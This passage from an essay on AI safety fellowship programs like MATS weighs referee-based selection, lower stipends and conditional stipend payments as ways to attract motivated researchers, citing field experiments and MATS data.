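The advantage is smaller once people are in the program. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in winter 2025–26, mentors gave fellows with such a referee an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. When MATS accounted for reviewers' scores, including one for motivation, knowing about the referee didn't improve its predictions of mentors' ratings.

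Relying on these references also favors people with connections, and 89% of applicants didn't have one. It would be fairer to ask any referee, such as a former manager or teacher, for an example of the applicant working hard on something that brought them no obvious benefit.

### Lower pay and conditional stipends

A lower stipend would deter some people who come for the money, but it would do little to deter people who come for the career. Suppose MATS cut its stipend from $19,200 to $10,000. An applicant who hopes to get a job at an AI company paying $240,000 a year would lose $9,200, about two weeks of that salary, and would probably still apply.

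The same cut would be much harder on a committed person without savings. If they had a free room, paid $1,000 a month in rent at home and were taxed at the rate assumed earlier for a MATS fellow, they would have about $1,190 a month left. That might be enough for a single person with no debts, but it wouldn't pay for childcare. Low pay selects for people who can afford to wait for a reward, including idealists with savings and ambitious people with rich parents.

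The Ugandan experiment is the best argument for lower pay, but the most socially motivated women there were put off by what they inferred about the job from the pay. An organizer may be able to avoid this by changing the advertisement. A program can describe the stipend as money for living expenses, as LASR Labs does, and explain the purpose of the work alongside it. It can also leave the amount out of headlines and state it clearly in the terms.

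Programs could also hold back part of the stipend, say a quarter, until the fellow submits a final report. This would discourage people who planned to collect the money and do little, but not fellows who come for the money and work hard, since a published paper also helps them get a well-paid job.

Research is also a poor fit for this kind of payment. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on a disease surveillance experiment, reports that financial incentives and community monitoring improved services while changes to recruitment did little. But officials can count reported cases of a disease. If a fellow's pay depends on a finished report, the safest choice is an easy project with a predictable result. The MATS mentor who found many projects shallow already saw a similar problem, because fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can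 quickly recognize.

Holding back a quarter of MATS's stipend would also delay $4,800 of each fellow's income, which would be hardest on those with rent to pay. The program could lend them the money, but would then have to collect repayment from anyone who didn't finish.

The condition would fit better after the main program, and the terms for MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort already make the funded extension depend on strong research potential. Everyone receives the full stipend for the first 12 weeks, and mentors can use that time to see how each fellow works and what they care about. Most fellows who apply for the extension get it, so the decision is not a very strict test. MATS could improve it by asking mentors what each fellow would work on if no employer or grantmaker were watching.
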